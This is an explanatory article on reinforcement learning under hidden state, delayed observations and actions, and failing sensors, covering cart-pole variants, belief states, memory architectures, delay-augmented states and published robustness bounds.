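# Hidden state, delay and failing sensors in reinforcement learning benchmarks, and what memory tasks show about agent reliability

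## What the agent sees, when it sees it, and what it must remember

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers compare learning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks with a common scoring rule. Most popular benchmarks give the agent all the information it needs at every step. Physical machines seldom have this, because sensors miss things, fail for a while or report late, and information that matters now may have been visible only a minute ago. Motors also respond with a lag. Some benchmarks therefore add these difficulties in measured amounts. They hide or corrupt part of the sensor data, delay observations or actions, or set tasks that an agent can solve only by remembering something from earlier. A high score shows that an agent can handle these simulated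 difficulties. It is harder to establish whether the agent would also cope with conditions it never trained in.

### A cart, a pole and a full set of sensors

In a standard beginner's task, a hinge joins a pole to the top of a cart, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart along a frictionless track. In the version that *Cart Pole* specifies for Gymnasium, a software library of such tasks, the agent receives an observation of four numbers at each time step: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. The agent then chooses an action, which is a push of fixed force to the left or right. The simulator advances the physics by one step, gives a reward of 1 and produces the next observation. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12° from the vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

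A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns the agent's information into a choice of action, often as a probability for each action. The agent learns a policy that maximises the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Many methods discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so the return becomes $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. A perfect cart-pole episode has a return of 500 without discounting and about 99 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

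The four numbers have a special property. Given them and the next push, the laws of motion fix what happens next, and nothing about the cart's earlier history would improve the prediction. They are the state: everything about the environment that bears on what follows, given the agent's action. In symbols,

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, \ldots, s_0, a_0).$$

This is the Markov property, and a task whose states have it is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Because of this property, a memoryless policy, one that looks only at the current observation, can be optimal when that observation is the state. Classical algorithms are guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy in that setting, but Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) point out in *POPGym* that these guarantees no longer hold when observations are ambiguous, incomplete or noisy.

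A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds an observation function to an MDP, between the state and the agent. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) write this function as $\Phi: \mathcal{S} \to \Delta\Omega$, which assigns each state a probability distribution over possible observations. $\Phi$ can describe most sensor problems. A masked sensor always deletes a component, a noisy one spreads the reading around its true value, and a flickering one blanks it with some probability. In each case, different states can produce the same observation. The equation above then fails when $o$ replaces $s$, because earlier observations and actions improve the prediction. The best action generally depends on the whole history.

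### Three changes to the cart

If the designer removes both velocity readings, a cart moving fast to the right through the centre looks exactly like a cart standing still there, though the two need different pushes. If the readings are clean, the agent can recover the missing velocities by storing one observation and one action. At 50 steps per second, a cart that was at 0.100 one step ago and is at 0.110 now has moved at an average of 0.5 units per second over that step. To get the exact current speed, the agent also needs the push applied during the step. Noise makes this estimate much less accurate, because an error of 0.001 in one of the two positions shifts the estimated speed by 0.05, a tenth of the true value. With noisy readings, the agent does better to average over more of the past.

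If the velocities are restored but the motor is delayed by three steps, a push chosen now takes effect three steps later. The four sensor readings are accurate and up to date, but they no longer make up the full state because three earlier pushes have yet to act. Each of those pushes is left or right, so any given reading is compatible with eight different futures before the agent's new command makes any difference. A good controller works out where the cart and pole will be once the three pushes have acted, and chooses its next push for that moment. The pending pushes have not moved anything yet, so the agent cannot infer them from the observations and has to store its own commands. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) built both kinds of cart-pole, one without velocities and one that combines delayed actions with noisy observations.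 They note that in the delayed version the agent must integrate past actions as well as past observations.

The last change adds a lamp and leaves the sensors and motor as they were. The observation shows whether the lamp is lit or dark only at the first step, and this determines whether the cart must finish in the right or the left half of the track to earn a bonus at step 500. An agent that has not stored the lamp's signal can balance the pole flawlessly and still finish on the wrong side half the time. The bonus also provides only a weak learning signal at the first step, because discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ reduces it to less than 1% of its face value.

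In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, Bakker (2001) used a closely related task that hid both velocities. A signal shown only for the first 50 steps indicated whether the agent's two actions meant left and right or the reverse. In ten runs, a simple recurrent network never learned to balance the pole beyond those 50 steps. An LSTM, a network designed to remember across long gaps, learned to balance it indefinitely under both action mappings in two of ten runs, and lasted hundreds or thousands of steps in the other eight.

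### How a memory model works

The full history of an episode grows with every step, which makes it an awkward input for a policy. A memory model condenses it. In the notation of Tao and colleagues,

$$m_t = \mu(o_t, a_t, m_{t-1}),$$

where the new memory $m_t$ depends on the latest observation, the latest action and the previous memory, and on nothing else. If $\mu$ is good, the memory and the next observation together do the work of the state. For the cart without velocities $m_t$ needs to hold the last position and push, for the cart with the slow motor the pending commands, and for the cart with the lamp a single bit. Nobody programs this content in. Training adjusts $\mu$ along with the policy, and the only signal is reward.

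Recurrent networks implement the formula directly, with a vector of fixed size as the memory. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, the update is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t,$$

where $h$ is the memory, $\tilde{h}_t$ is new content and $z_t$, the gate, is a number between 0 and 1 for each entry, computed from the current input and the old memory. An entry with its gate near 0 keeps its value. How near is a demanding matter over long episodes: a gate stuck at 0.01 leaves less than 1% of the lamp's signal after 500 steps, and a gate at 0.001 leaves about 60%. So a recurrent network has no built-in horizon, but it has to learn to hold on, and the training signal that would teach it tends to vanish or blow up as it travels back through many steps. Bakker's LSTM addresses this with cells through which the error signal passes undiminished. Recurrent networks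 are cheap to run and slow to train, since each step has to wait for the one before.

State-space models also carry a memory of fixed size, but update it linearly. Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023), in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give the recurrence as

$$x_n = \bar{A} x_{n-1} + \bar{B} u_n,$$

with $u_n$ the input and $x_n$ the memory. An input from $n$ steps ago survives as $\bar{A}^n \bar{B} u$, so how fast the model forgets depends on the matrix $\bar{A}$, which training sets once, whereas a GRU's gate can react to each new input. Special starting values for $\bar{A}$ help it preserve a long history. Linearity also lets a computer combine the steps in any grouping, so that training on a long sequence runs in parallel while the cost per step in use stays constant. One difficulty was peculiar to reinforcement learning: training data often arrive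 in chunks that span two episodes, and without a reset the lamp signal of one episode would leak into the next. Lu and colleagues added a reset flag that leaves the parallel computation intact. On a simple task with a cue at the first step and a decision some steps later, their model and a transformer reached a perfect score in the median run, and the recurrent network did not.

A transformer compresses its past inputs much less. It stores a representation of each one and, at every step, uses a procedure called attention to compute which of them to draw on. It can use any input within the stored stretch, however old, but loses inputs that drop out of it. The stretch can cover the whole episode, but the computation required grows with the square of its length, according to Lu and colleagues, so many agents use a fixed window instead. *Decision Titan* (2026) reports that a transformer with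 a five-step window failed a task whose cue lay six steps back, while the same kind of model with an added long-term memory solved it. Frame stacking, which feeds the policy the last few observations side by side, has the same limit.

### Weak and strong partial observability

These limits suggest dividing tasks by how far back the agent must remember. Partial observability is weak when a few recent steps are enough to recover what the agent needs, and strong when something from arbitrarily far back still matters. The cart without velocities is a weak case, and so is the cart with the slow motor, but only if the agent also keeps its past commands. The cart with the lamp is a strong case. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) label their tasks in much the same way, by whether the reward depends on a constant number $k$ of recent steps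 or on the whole episode of $n$ steps. Frame stacking or a fixed window can be enough for the first kind of task but not for the second.

Masking can create a need for short-term or long-term memory, depending on what is masked. POPGym's Stateless Cartpole hides the cart's positions but leaves the velocities, so the agent has to add up velocities to find out where it is. Morad and colleagues class their masked control tasks as needing only short-term memory, whereas Wang and colleagues class a pixel version of this task as one that depends on the whole episode. The physics partly supports both classifications. Gravity tips a leaning pole faster the further it leans, so the agent can work out the angle from a few successive angular velocities and the pushes applied. The track is the same everywhere, so the agent can't work out the cart's position from recent motion. It has to sum the velocities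 from the start, and the errors accumulate. The label on a task is not a reliable guide either, since Lu and colleagues describe Stateless Cartpole as the version *without velocities*, which would make it a much easier test of memory.

The distinction matters because much of the evidence comes from weak cases. According to Tao and colleagues, an agent needs only a few previous steps to recover velocity in half of the masked control tasks, and masked control and single-frame Atari games together make up a substantial part of published evaluations. An agent can score well on these tasks even if it cannot remember the lamp's signal for one second.

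### From the T-Maze to the dedicated suites

Bakker's paper also introduced this field to the T-Maze, a corridor where a sign at the start shows the agent which way to turn at the far end. In 2016, Duan and colleagues included limited sensors and delayed actions in a general suite of 31 control tasks. Suites with memory or partial observability among their stated targets followed, starting with bsuite in 2020. The POMDP baselines of Ni and colleagues, Memory Gym, and the Memory Maze of *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* appeared in 2022, and POPGym in 2023. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, which has memory tasks for robots, and POBAX, by Tao and colleagues, appeared in 2025, and POPGym Arcade in 2026.

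### Training with a fault and meeting one later

"The agent copes without its velocity sensor" can describe two different experiments. In one, the sensor is missing throughout training and testing, so the agent has both the opportunity and the incentive to learn to remember successive positions and compare them. In the other, the agent trains with all four readings and the velocity sensor fails afterwards, say at step 200 of a test episode. The network's input still has a slot for velocity, which perhaps now reads zero. That is also the valid reading for a stationary cart, and training with a sensor that always worked never rewarded the policy for checking velocity against the positions.

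Duan and colleagues trained agents under each stressor they tested. Their score is the average return over all training iterations, including early failures, so it measures how fast and how well an algorithm learns under a stressor, not how a trained agent handles an unfamiliar fault. Training can also vary the fault from episode to episode. This prepares the agent for the range of faults it has met, but an outage longer than any in training is still new to it.

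The POMDP definition also covers the sudden failure if the state includes whether the sensor is working. An agent trained only with working sensors has had no practice in inferring whether one has failed. Morad and colleagues cite a related 2021 finding by Ghosh and colleagues that policies trained as if the world were an MDP fail to generalise when deployed, because what the agent does not know about its new surroundings acts as hidden state. Memory can make matters worse, since a recurrent network that can keep a lamp signal for 500 steps can also keep a bad reading. When Wang and colleagues corrupted a single past observation after training, the disturbance could persist in the agent's memory and alter its decisions much later.

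## What theory says missing and late information must cost

An agent that scores poorly when information is hidden or late may be doing as well as that information allows, or it may have failed to learn a better policy. A benchmark score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but in small problems one can do so by calculating the best achievable result. The same calculations show which failures come from a lack of memory and which come from difficulties that were absent from training.

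### The belief state

In the Tiger problem, a standard small POMDP, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. At each step the agent can open a door or listen. In the usual version, an agent that listens loses 1 point and hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. It gains 10 points for opening the door to the treasure and loses 100 for opening the door to the tiger.

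Suppose the agent starts from even odds and hears a growl on the left. The probability that the tiger is there is now 85%, and opening the right-hand door would bring 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. If a second growl also comes from the left, the probability rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, and opening the right-hand door would bring about +6.7 points on average. If the second growl comes from the right, the odds are even again. So an agent that has just heard the tiger on the left should sometimes open the right-hand door and sometimes keep listening, depending on what it heard earlier. A memoryless policy depends only on the latest growl, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

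The belief state, or belief, is the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, write its update as

$$b'(s') \propto Z(o \mid a, s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

Here $T$ gives the probability that action $a$ moves the environment from $s$ to $s'$, and $Z$ gives the probability of observing $o$ on arrival in $s'$. The sum uses the old belief and the dynamics to compute the probability of each next state. Multiplying by $Z$ then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

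The belief update needs the previous belief, the last action and the new observation, which are also the inputs of a memory model. An agent should act the same way after any two histories that lead to the same belief, so if it tracks its belief, it can forget the history. In the Tiger problem, the agent only needs to remember how many more growls have come from one side than from the other since it last opened a door. A trained network is not given $T$ and $Z$, so it has to learn some substitute for the belief, and training on reward pushes it to keep only the parts that affect its choices.

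Treating beliefs as states turns a POMDP back into an MDP, but one with infinitely many states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that optimal planning under partial observability is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general algorithm is even less likely to exist than one for NP-complete problems. They also showed that an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even with unlimited computation beforehand. Designers of large partially observable benchmarks therefore usually can't calculate the best possible score and have to compare agents with one another.

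### A delay becomes part of the state

A known, constant delay is a much milder problem. Suppose each observation shows the full state but arrives $d$ steps late. At time $t$ the agent knows the old state $s_{t-d}$ and every action it has taken since. Together these form the augmented state

$$\tilde{s}_t = (s_{t-d},\, a_{t-d},\, a_{t-d+1},\, \ldots,\, a_{t-1}).$$

One step later, the observation of $s_{t-d+1}$ arrives. Its probabilities depend only on $s_{t-d}$ and $a_{t-d}$, both in the list. The agent drops the oldest action and adds its newest one at the end. The augmented state therefore has the Markov property, and anything older would be redundant. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) derived reductions of this kind for constant and random delays. The resulting process is an ordinary MDP with a larger state space.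 The argument relies on the agent being able to collect a cost at a different step without changing the problem, as long as the discounting accounts for the shift.

Adding the pending actions to the state increases the number of states from $|\mathcal{S}|$ to $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|^d$. With 100 states, 4 actions and a delay of 5 steps, this gives 100 × 4⁵ = 102,400 augmented states. A delay of 10 steps gives more than 100 million. This growth makes algorithms that store a separate value for every state impractical. A neural network doesn't need such a table, and each extra step of delay adds only one action to its input, but it still has to learn how the pending actions combine. Liotet (2023) points out in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* that the larger state space can slow learning drastically.

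In Liotet's account of the result by Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, observation delay and action delay add up, and the agent needs one past action for each step of the total delay. A robot with a camera lag of two steps and a motor lag of three therefore faces the same decision problem as one with only a motor lag of five. In *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also include the policy's computation time in the total.

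The equivalence between observation delay and action delay has limits that matter for benchmark design. If observations are late but rewards arrive immediately, each reward contains information about the present state, which the agent has not yet seen. With an action delay, the agent already sees the present state, so an immediate reward adds no information about it. Inference latency also differs from an ordinary delay if computing an action takes longer than a time step, because the agent must then start computing its next action before it knows its previous one.

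The start of an episode can also distort a comparison. With a delay of $d$, the first $d$ actions must be chosen some other way before the agent takes control, and Liotet chooses them at random in his experiments. He gives the example of a task that rewards speed and in which the only action is to accelerate. The delayed agent takes control when the vehicle is already moving, so it collects more reward than an agent without a delay. Two benchmarks with the same delay can therefore produce different returns because they handle the first $d$ steps differently.

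### How much a delay costs in one dimension

Consider a point on a line that an agent tries to hold at 0. Its position changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + w_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's push and $w_t$ is a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, independent from step to step. The penalty at each step is the squared distance from 0. Without a delay, the best push is $a_t = -x_t$. It cancels the current error and leaves only the new disturbance, so the mean squared error is $\sigma^2$.

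Now let the position readings arrive $d$ steps late. An agent that remembers its own pushes can estimate the present position by adding them to the old reading:

$$\hat{x}_t = x_{t-d} + a_{t-d} + \cdots + a_{t-1}.$$

The true position differs from this estimate by the sum of the $d$ disturbances since the reading, which the agent cannot predict. If it pushes by $-\hat{x}_t$, those disturbances remain and one more is added during the step, so the mean squared error is $(d+1)\sigma^2$. No policy can do better. A delay of five steps therefore makes the error six times as large as it would be with no delay. If $\sigma^2 = 0$, the error is zero at any delay once the agent has received and acted on the first reading.

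The result for $\sigma^2 = 0$ extends to any environment with deterministic dynamics, provided the agent has a perfect model of them. The agent can calculate the present state from the old one and the actions it has taken since, then act as it would have without the delay. Liotet describes this as well known and attributes the unavoidable loss of performance from delay to randomness in the environment. The cart-pole simulator is deterministic, so after the first few steps a slow motor need not reduce the score of an agent that has accurate readings and stores its commands. Any drop in that agent's score then reflects how hard the delayed task is to learn.

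Real dynamics are rarely deterministic, and guarantees weaken quickly as randomness increases. Liotet reports a bound by Walsh and colleagues for environments in which every action has one outcome that occurs with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. An agent that predicts the present state and then applies the undelayed policy loses at most $\gamma\epsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ in expected return, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 99. The largest possible return is 100, so the bound is almost uninformative at that level of randomness.

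An agent in the one-dimensional task could also treat the old reading as current and push by $a_t = -x_{t-d}$. If there are no disturbances and the point has been resting at 1, a delay of one step makes its position cycle endlessly through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, because the agent keeps correcting an error it has already corrected. With a delay of two steps, the position runs 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 3, 0, −4, −7, and the swings grow by about 15% per step on average.

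This agent behaves like one trained without a delay and then run with one. An agent trained with the delay, but without memory, could learn to make smaller corrections. For the rule $a_t = -k\,x_{t-d}$, the best value of $k$ is about 0.47 at a delay of one step and 0.29 at two. With the disturbances restored, the mean squared errors are as follows.

| Delay | Remembers its pushes | No memory, gain tuned to the delay | No memory, gain tuned to no delay |
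|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| 1 step | $2\sigma^2$ | about $2.4\sigma^2$ | grows steadily, by about $\tfrac{2}{3}\sigma^2$ per step |
| 2 steps | $3\sigma^2$ | about $3.9\sigma^2$ | grows exponentially |

Memory has modest value here, accounting for the difference between 2.4 and 2 at one step of delay. The runaway error in the last column comes from using a policy under a delay it was not tuned for. Comparing a recurrent agent trained with the delay to a memoryless agent trained without it would overstate the value of memory, because the difference would also include the effect of training with the delay.

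In many tasks, such as the delayed cart-pole of Duan and colleagues, observations are both late and noisy. According to *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations* (1999), an agent whose noisy observations arrive $k$ steps late needs its belief about the state $k$ steps ago and the actions it has taken since. With noisy observations, the delay can do harm even when the dynamics are perfectly predictable, because the agent must predict from an uncertain starting state.

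### Delays that vary or that the agent cannot see

Random delays make the augmented state harder to construct because, as Lee and colleagues describe, observations can arrive out of order, several at once or not at all for a while. If every observation carries a time stamp, the agent can still sort them, and the augmented state varies in length. Liotet describes a related method that adds the current values of the delays to the state, which restores the Markov property and lets the agent learn how the delays behave.

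If the delay has a known maximum, $o_{\max}$, the simplest remedy is to use every observation exactly $o_{\max}$ steps after the environment generated it, as the conservative agent of Lee and colleagues does. This makes a random delay constant, so any method for constant delays applies. The added error depends on how often long delays occur. Suppose readings in the one-dimensional task take one step 90% of the time and ten steps otherwise. An agent that always uses the freshest time-stamped reading has a mean squared error of about $2.1\sigma^2$, compared with $11\sigma^2$ for one that waits until each reading is ten steps old.

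Action delays are harder to handle, because when the agent sends a command, it often can't know how long the delay will be. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, consider an agent that controls a machine over a network without knowing which commands have arrived and which are still in transit. In the one-dimensional task, suppose the last reading was 4 and the agent has sent a push of −4. If the push has taken effect, the point is near 0 and needs no correction, but if the command was lost, the point is still near 4. The agent's list of past actions no longer determines the current state, even without random disturbances, so the problem is a POMDP again.

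Wikman and colleagues reduce the difficulty by moving part of the decision to the machine. The agent sends a table of commands, with each row meant for a different arrival time. The machine measures the actual delay on its own clock and uses the matching row. It also reports past delays to the agent. The agent still doesn't know which packets are in transit, but it can choose a suitable action for each possible delay. Wikman and colleagues criticise fixed waiting as overly conservative because it gives every command the worst delay, even if most would have arrived almost at once.

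### A bound on what failing sensors cost

Delayed information eventually arrives, but a failed sensor's readings are gone, and a policy trained with working sensors may react badly to whatever replaces them. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the resulting loss. In the paper's model, each sensor has fixed probabilities of failing and recovering at each step, and it reads zero while failed. Groups of sensors can also fail together, for instance because they share a power line.

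At each step they compare the action the policy would choose with all sensors working and the action it chooses with the failed ones set to zero. They value both by $Q^\pi$, the expected return from taking an action and then following the policy with all sensors intact. The discounted sum of these gaps, each taken as a positive number, is their measure of loss. Its mean $\mu$ satisfies

$$\mu \leq \frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma} \sum_i (1-\pi_i)\,\bar{h}_i,$$

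where $1-\pi_i$ is the fraction of time that sensor $i$ is down and $\bar{h}_i$ is the average size of its signal. The argument takes three steps. Setting a sensor to zero changes the policy's input by the size of the missing signal. A smooth policy changes its action by at most $L_\pi$ times that amount, and the value of the action changes by at most $L_Q$ times the change in the action. Summing over time with discounting gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. With both constants equal to 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and one sensor that is down 10% of the time with an average signal of 0.8, the mean loss is at most 8.

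This bound on the mean loss depends only on the sensor's total down-time. It is the same for a sensor with a 10% chance of failing at each working step and a 90% chance of recovering at each failed step as for one with chances of 1% and 9%. Both are down on 10% of steps in the long run, although outages last about 1.1 steps on average for the first and about 11 for the second.

Burstiness matters for how far a single run can deviate from the mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss exceeds $\mu$ by no more than $D$ times the largest possible loss in one step. Writing $\ell$ for $\ln(2/\delta)$, the formula for this multiple is

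$$D = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\ell\tau + \sqrt{2\ell\tau/(1-\gamma^2)},$$

with a cap at $1/(1-\gamma)$. The quantity $\tau$ measures how slowly the combined process of environment and sensor failures forgets its past. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues give an approximate formula for the contribution of the failures to $\tau$, which comes to 1.4 for the short outages and 14 for the long ones. At 95% confidence and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives about 29 for short outages and 140 for long ones. The cap is 100, which is what the largest possible loss at every step would add up to. For outages of only 11 steps, then, the high-probability part of the bound is already no better than assuming the worst throughout.

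The bound on the mean also assumes that sensor failures are independent of the state. Some faults plainly violate this, such as a camera that stops working whenever the robot faces the sun. Lasting outages can also violate it, even when they occur purely by chance. If a cart loses its velocity reading for twenty steps, its pushes get worse and it drifts into positions it would normally avoid. Large signals then coincide with failed sensors because the failure helped to cause them. This doesn't happen when failures are drawn independently at each step, because the current failure has had no time to affect the state.

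Following the states that an agent with working sensors would visit could restore independence, but the sum would then no longer measure the impaired agent's loss. A standard identity in reinforcement learning equates the true expected loss with the sum of the signed gaps only if the gaps are taken over the states that the impaired agent reaches. Replacing the average signal $\bar{h}_i$ with the sensor's maximum reading gives a weaker mean bound that holds without independence and still grows in proportion to down-time. This bound may be much looser, and the smoothness constants in either bound are hard to estimate for a trained network.

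The theorem also does not explain why memory should help. It covers a policy that acts only on the current masked observation, so the bound has no term for what the agent could recover from earlier readings. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also trained agents with several memory models under failing sensors, but the support for that comparison comes from the experiments, not the theorem. The bound on the loss is smaller for policies that react weakly to their inputs. A policy that ignores its sensors has $L_\pi = 0$ and loses nothing when they fail, even if it performs badly.

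### How wrong the sensor model may be

A designer may want to turn the question round and ask how much sensor error a finished policy can tolerate. Kraske and colleagues call this the Policy Observation Robustness Problem. It starts from a fixed policy, a POMDP with the assumed observation function $Z_0$, and the largest acceptable loss of value $\Delta$. The answer is the largest $\delta$ for which

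$$V_{Z_0} - V_{Z'} \leq \Delta$$

holds for every observation function $Z'$ whose probabilities all lie within $\delta$ of those in $Z_0$. Unlike the sensor-failure bound, this covers policies with memory, provided that the memory has a finite number of settings. Each setting prescribes an action, and each observation moves the policy to another setting.

The answer depends on whether the error may change during deployment. In the sticky variant, a hypothetical adversary picks one wrong observation function and has to keep it, as with a sensor miscalibrated at the factory. In the non-sticky variant, the adversary may choose a different error for each history. Kraske and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rover that must decide whether to cross a patch of sand. The sand is passable if its grains are either large and smooth or small and angular. The rover estimates the grain size,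 then the texture.

Suppose the sand is large-grained and angular, so the rover would get stuck in it. If the rover has correctly judged the grains to be large, mistaking angular sand for smooth sends it into the sand. If it has wrongly judged them to be small, the same mistake about texture makes it take the safe detour. A sticky adversary must use the same error rate in both cases, so some of its damage cancels out. A non-sticky adversary can corrupt the texture reading only when the error does harm. The tolerance in the non-sticky variant is therefore never larger than in the sticky one, which makes it a cautious estimate of the sticky tolerance.

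It is also easier to compute. Increasing $\delta$ never improves the worst case, so an algorithm can find the answer by repeatedly halving an interval. In the non-sticky variant, Kraske and colleagues prove that the adversary gains nothing from tracking the history beyond the policy's current memory setting, so each check takes polynomial time. In the sticky variant, the adversary has to use the same error in many situations, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

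The tolerances differ enormously between tasks. In the Tiger problem, changing the observation probabilities by 0.0031 is enough to reduce a near-optimal policy's value by 5%, and changing them by 0.047 reduces it by 85%. The larger change corresponds to hearing the tiger correctly about 80% of the time instead of the usual 85%. It does so much damage because the policy opens a door after hearing two more growls from one side than from the other. That decision is wrong 3% of the time at 85% hearing accuracy and almost 6% of the time at 80.3%, and each mistake loses 100 points. In RockSample, where a rover looks for valuable rocks on a grid, it takes a change of 0.14 to reduce the policy's value by 5%. Even an unrestricted change reduces it by no more than 35%, because the policy still gets most of the reward from its other knowledge.

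These guarantees cover errors in how often known observations occur. The definition excludes any observation that is impossible under $Z_0$ in a given situation. If the designer assumed an accurate velocity sensor, for example, it excludes a reading of zero from a failed sensor while the cart is moving fast. A policy can therefore have a large certified tolerance for miscalibration but no guarantee for a fault that its designer left out of the model.

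### An unfamiliar environment as hidden state

A designer who cannot list every fault in advance is uncertain about which environment the agent will face. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2021 that this uncertainty is itself a form of partial observability, even when the agent's sensors reveal the full physical state. Training data $D$ are compatible with many possible environments $M$, some more probable than others. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ at test time is the average

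$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its return in environment $M$. This is exactly the return in a POMDP whose hidden state includes the identity of $M$. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, because what is hidden is a gap in the agent's knowledge and the sensors may be perfect. An optimal agent keeps a belief about $M$ and revises it from what happens during the test.

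They illustrate the idea with a game in which the agent sees an image and guesses its label until it gets it right. Suppose that, for a new image, the training data support three labels with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A policy that always guesses the most likely label never finishes in 40% of cases. A memoryless policy does better by guessing at random, and with the best choice of odds it needs about 2.7 guesses on average. An agent that remembers which labels have failed can try them from most to least likely, and needs 1.5 guesses on average. But an agent that has learned the labels of all its training images never makes a second guess during training, so it is never penalized for repeating a wrong answer or rewarded for remembering one.

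When the cart's velocity sensor fails during a test, a reading that disagrees with successive positions is evidence of a fault. An ideal agent would soon stop relying on the sensor, provided it gave failure a nonzero probability at the start, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Ordinary training doesn't calculate such probabilities. It only adjusts the policy to earn reward in the training environments.

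## Experiments that remove or corrupt sensors

Results on faulty sensors, and how much memory can help, depend heavily on which faults a benchmark includes. With some faults, an agent can still get useful information from other sensors or from recent readings. Other faults destroy the information permanently or give no sign that anything is wrong.

### What memory can recover

Permanent masking removes the same components of the observation at every step. An agent can easily recover hidden velocities from recent positions and pushes, but hidden positions are harder to recover. If the cart starts at an unknown point on its track, even an agent with perfect memory can't work out the cart's position from velocities alone until the cart reaches an end of the track.

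Gaussian noise adds a random error to each reading. Averaging 25 independent readings of a fixed quantity cuts the typical error to a fifth, but readings of a moving object go out of date, so the agent also has to predict the motion. How much past readings help depends on the task. Suppose an agent tries to hold the point on a line at 0, without a delay, and each position reading has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the same as the random disturbance. An agent with perfect memory then has a long-run mean squared error of about $1.62\sigma^2$, and so does a memoryless agent that pushes back by 0.62 times the latest reading. Memory doesn't help here because the best push always brings the expected position to 0, whatever happened before. If the pushes were too weak to do that in one step, earlier readings would help.

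A blank frame removes the whole observation for a step. The agent can compensate by remembering the last good frame and extrapolating from it. If each frame has an independent 50% chance of being blank, a four-frame stack is entirely blank only once in 16 steps on average, and ten frames in a row are blank about once in a thousand. Independent dropout of single sensors is usually milder, since even a memoryless policy can use the sensors that still work.

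Lasting outages can cause large errors. In the noise-free version of the one-dimensional task, an agent that has missed ten readings in a row has the same information as one whose readings arrive ten steps late, so its mean squared error is 11 times the normal value. If several sensors fail together, the agent also loses the readings that could have made up for a single failed sensor.

A stuck sensor keeps repeating an old value. Each reading looks valid on its own, so the agent needs memory just to notice the fault, for instance by detecting that the reported position hasn't changed after several hard pushes. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) distinguishes a sensor that outputs zero from one stuck at a larger constant (5 in its experiments). A memoryless policy might take the zero for a normal reading, while the larger constant may be far outside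 the values it saw in training.

An agent can also cope with a sensor fault without recovering the lost information. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* compares two agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm. The agent trained with random values on one uninformative sensor learned to disregard it, while the agent trained without them remained highly sensitive to its value. The paper also includes a controller that drives the joints with fixed rhythms and uses no sensors, so sensor faults cannot affect it. On tasks that such a controller can handle, a good score under sensor failure may only mean that the agent relies little on its sensors.

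### Hidden velocities and flickering screens

Duan and colleagues hid all velocities in a version of their basic control tasks and trained recurrent policies on it. On cart-pole balancing, the best algorithm was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. Its return averaged 960 over training, compared with 4,870 for a memoryless policy with full sensors. Nearly all of that gap arises because episodes lasted at most 100 steps with hidden velocities and 500 with full sensors. A policy can earn at most 10 points per step, so the two scores are 96% and 97% of the maximum.

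However, rescaling doesn't make the tasks equivalent. Balancing a pole for 100 steps is easier than balancing it for 500. In the swing-up version, where the pole starts low and the agent must first raise it, a shorter episode makes the task harder because raising the pole takes up more of the available time. On the swing-up task, TRPO scored 49% of the maximum with full sensors and 4.5% without velocities, but it is unclear from these results how much of that drop is due to the missing sensors.

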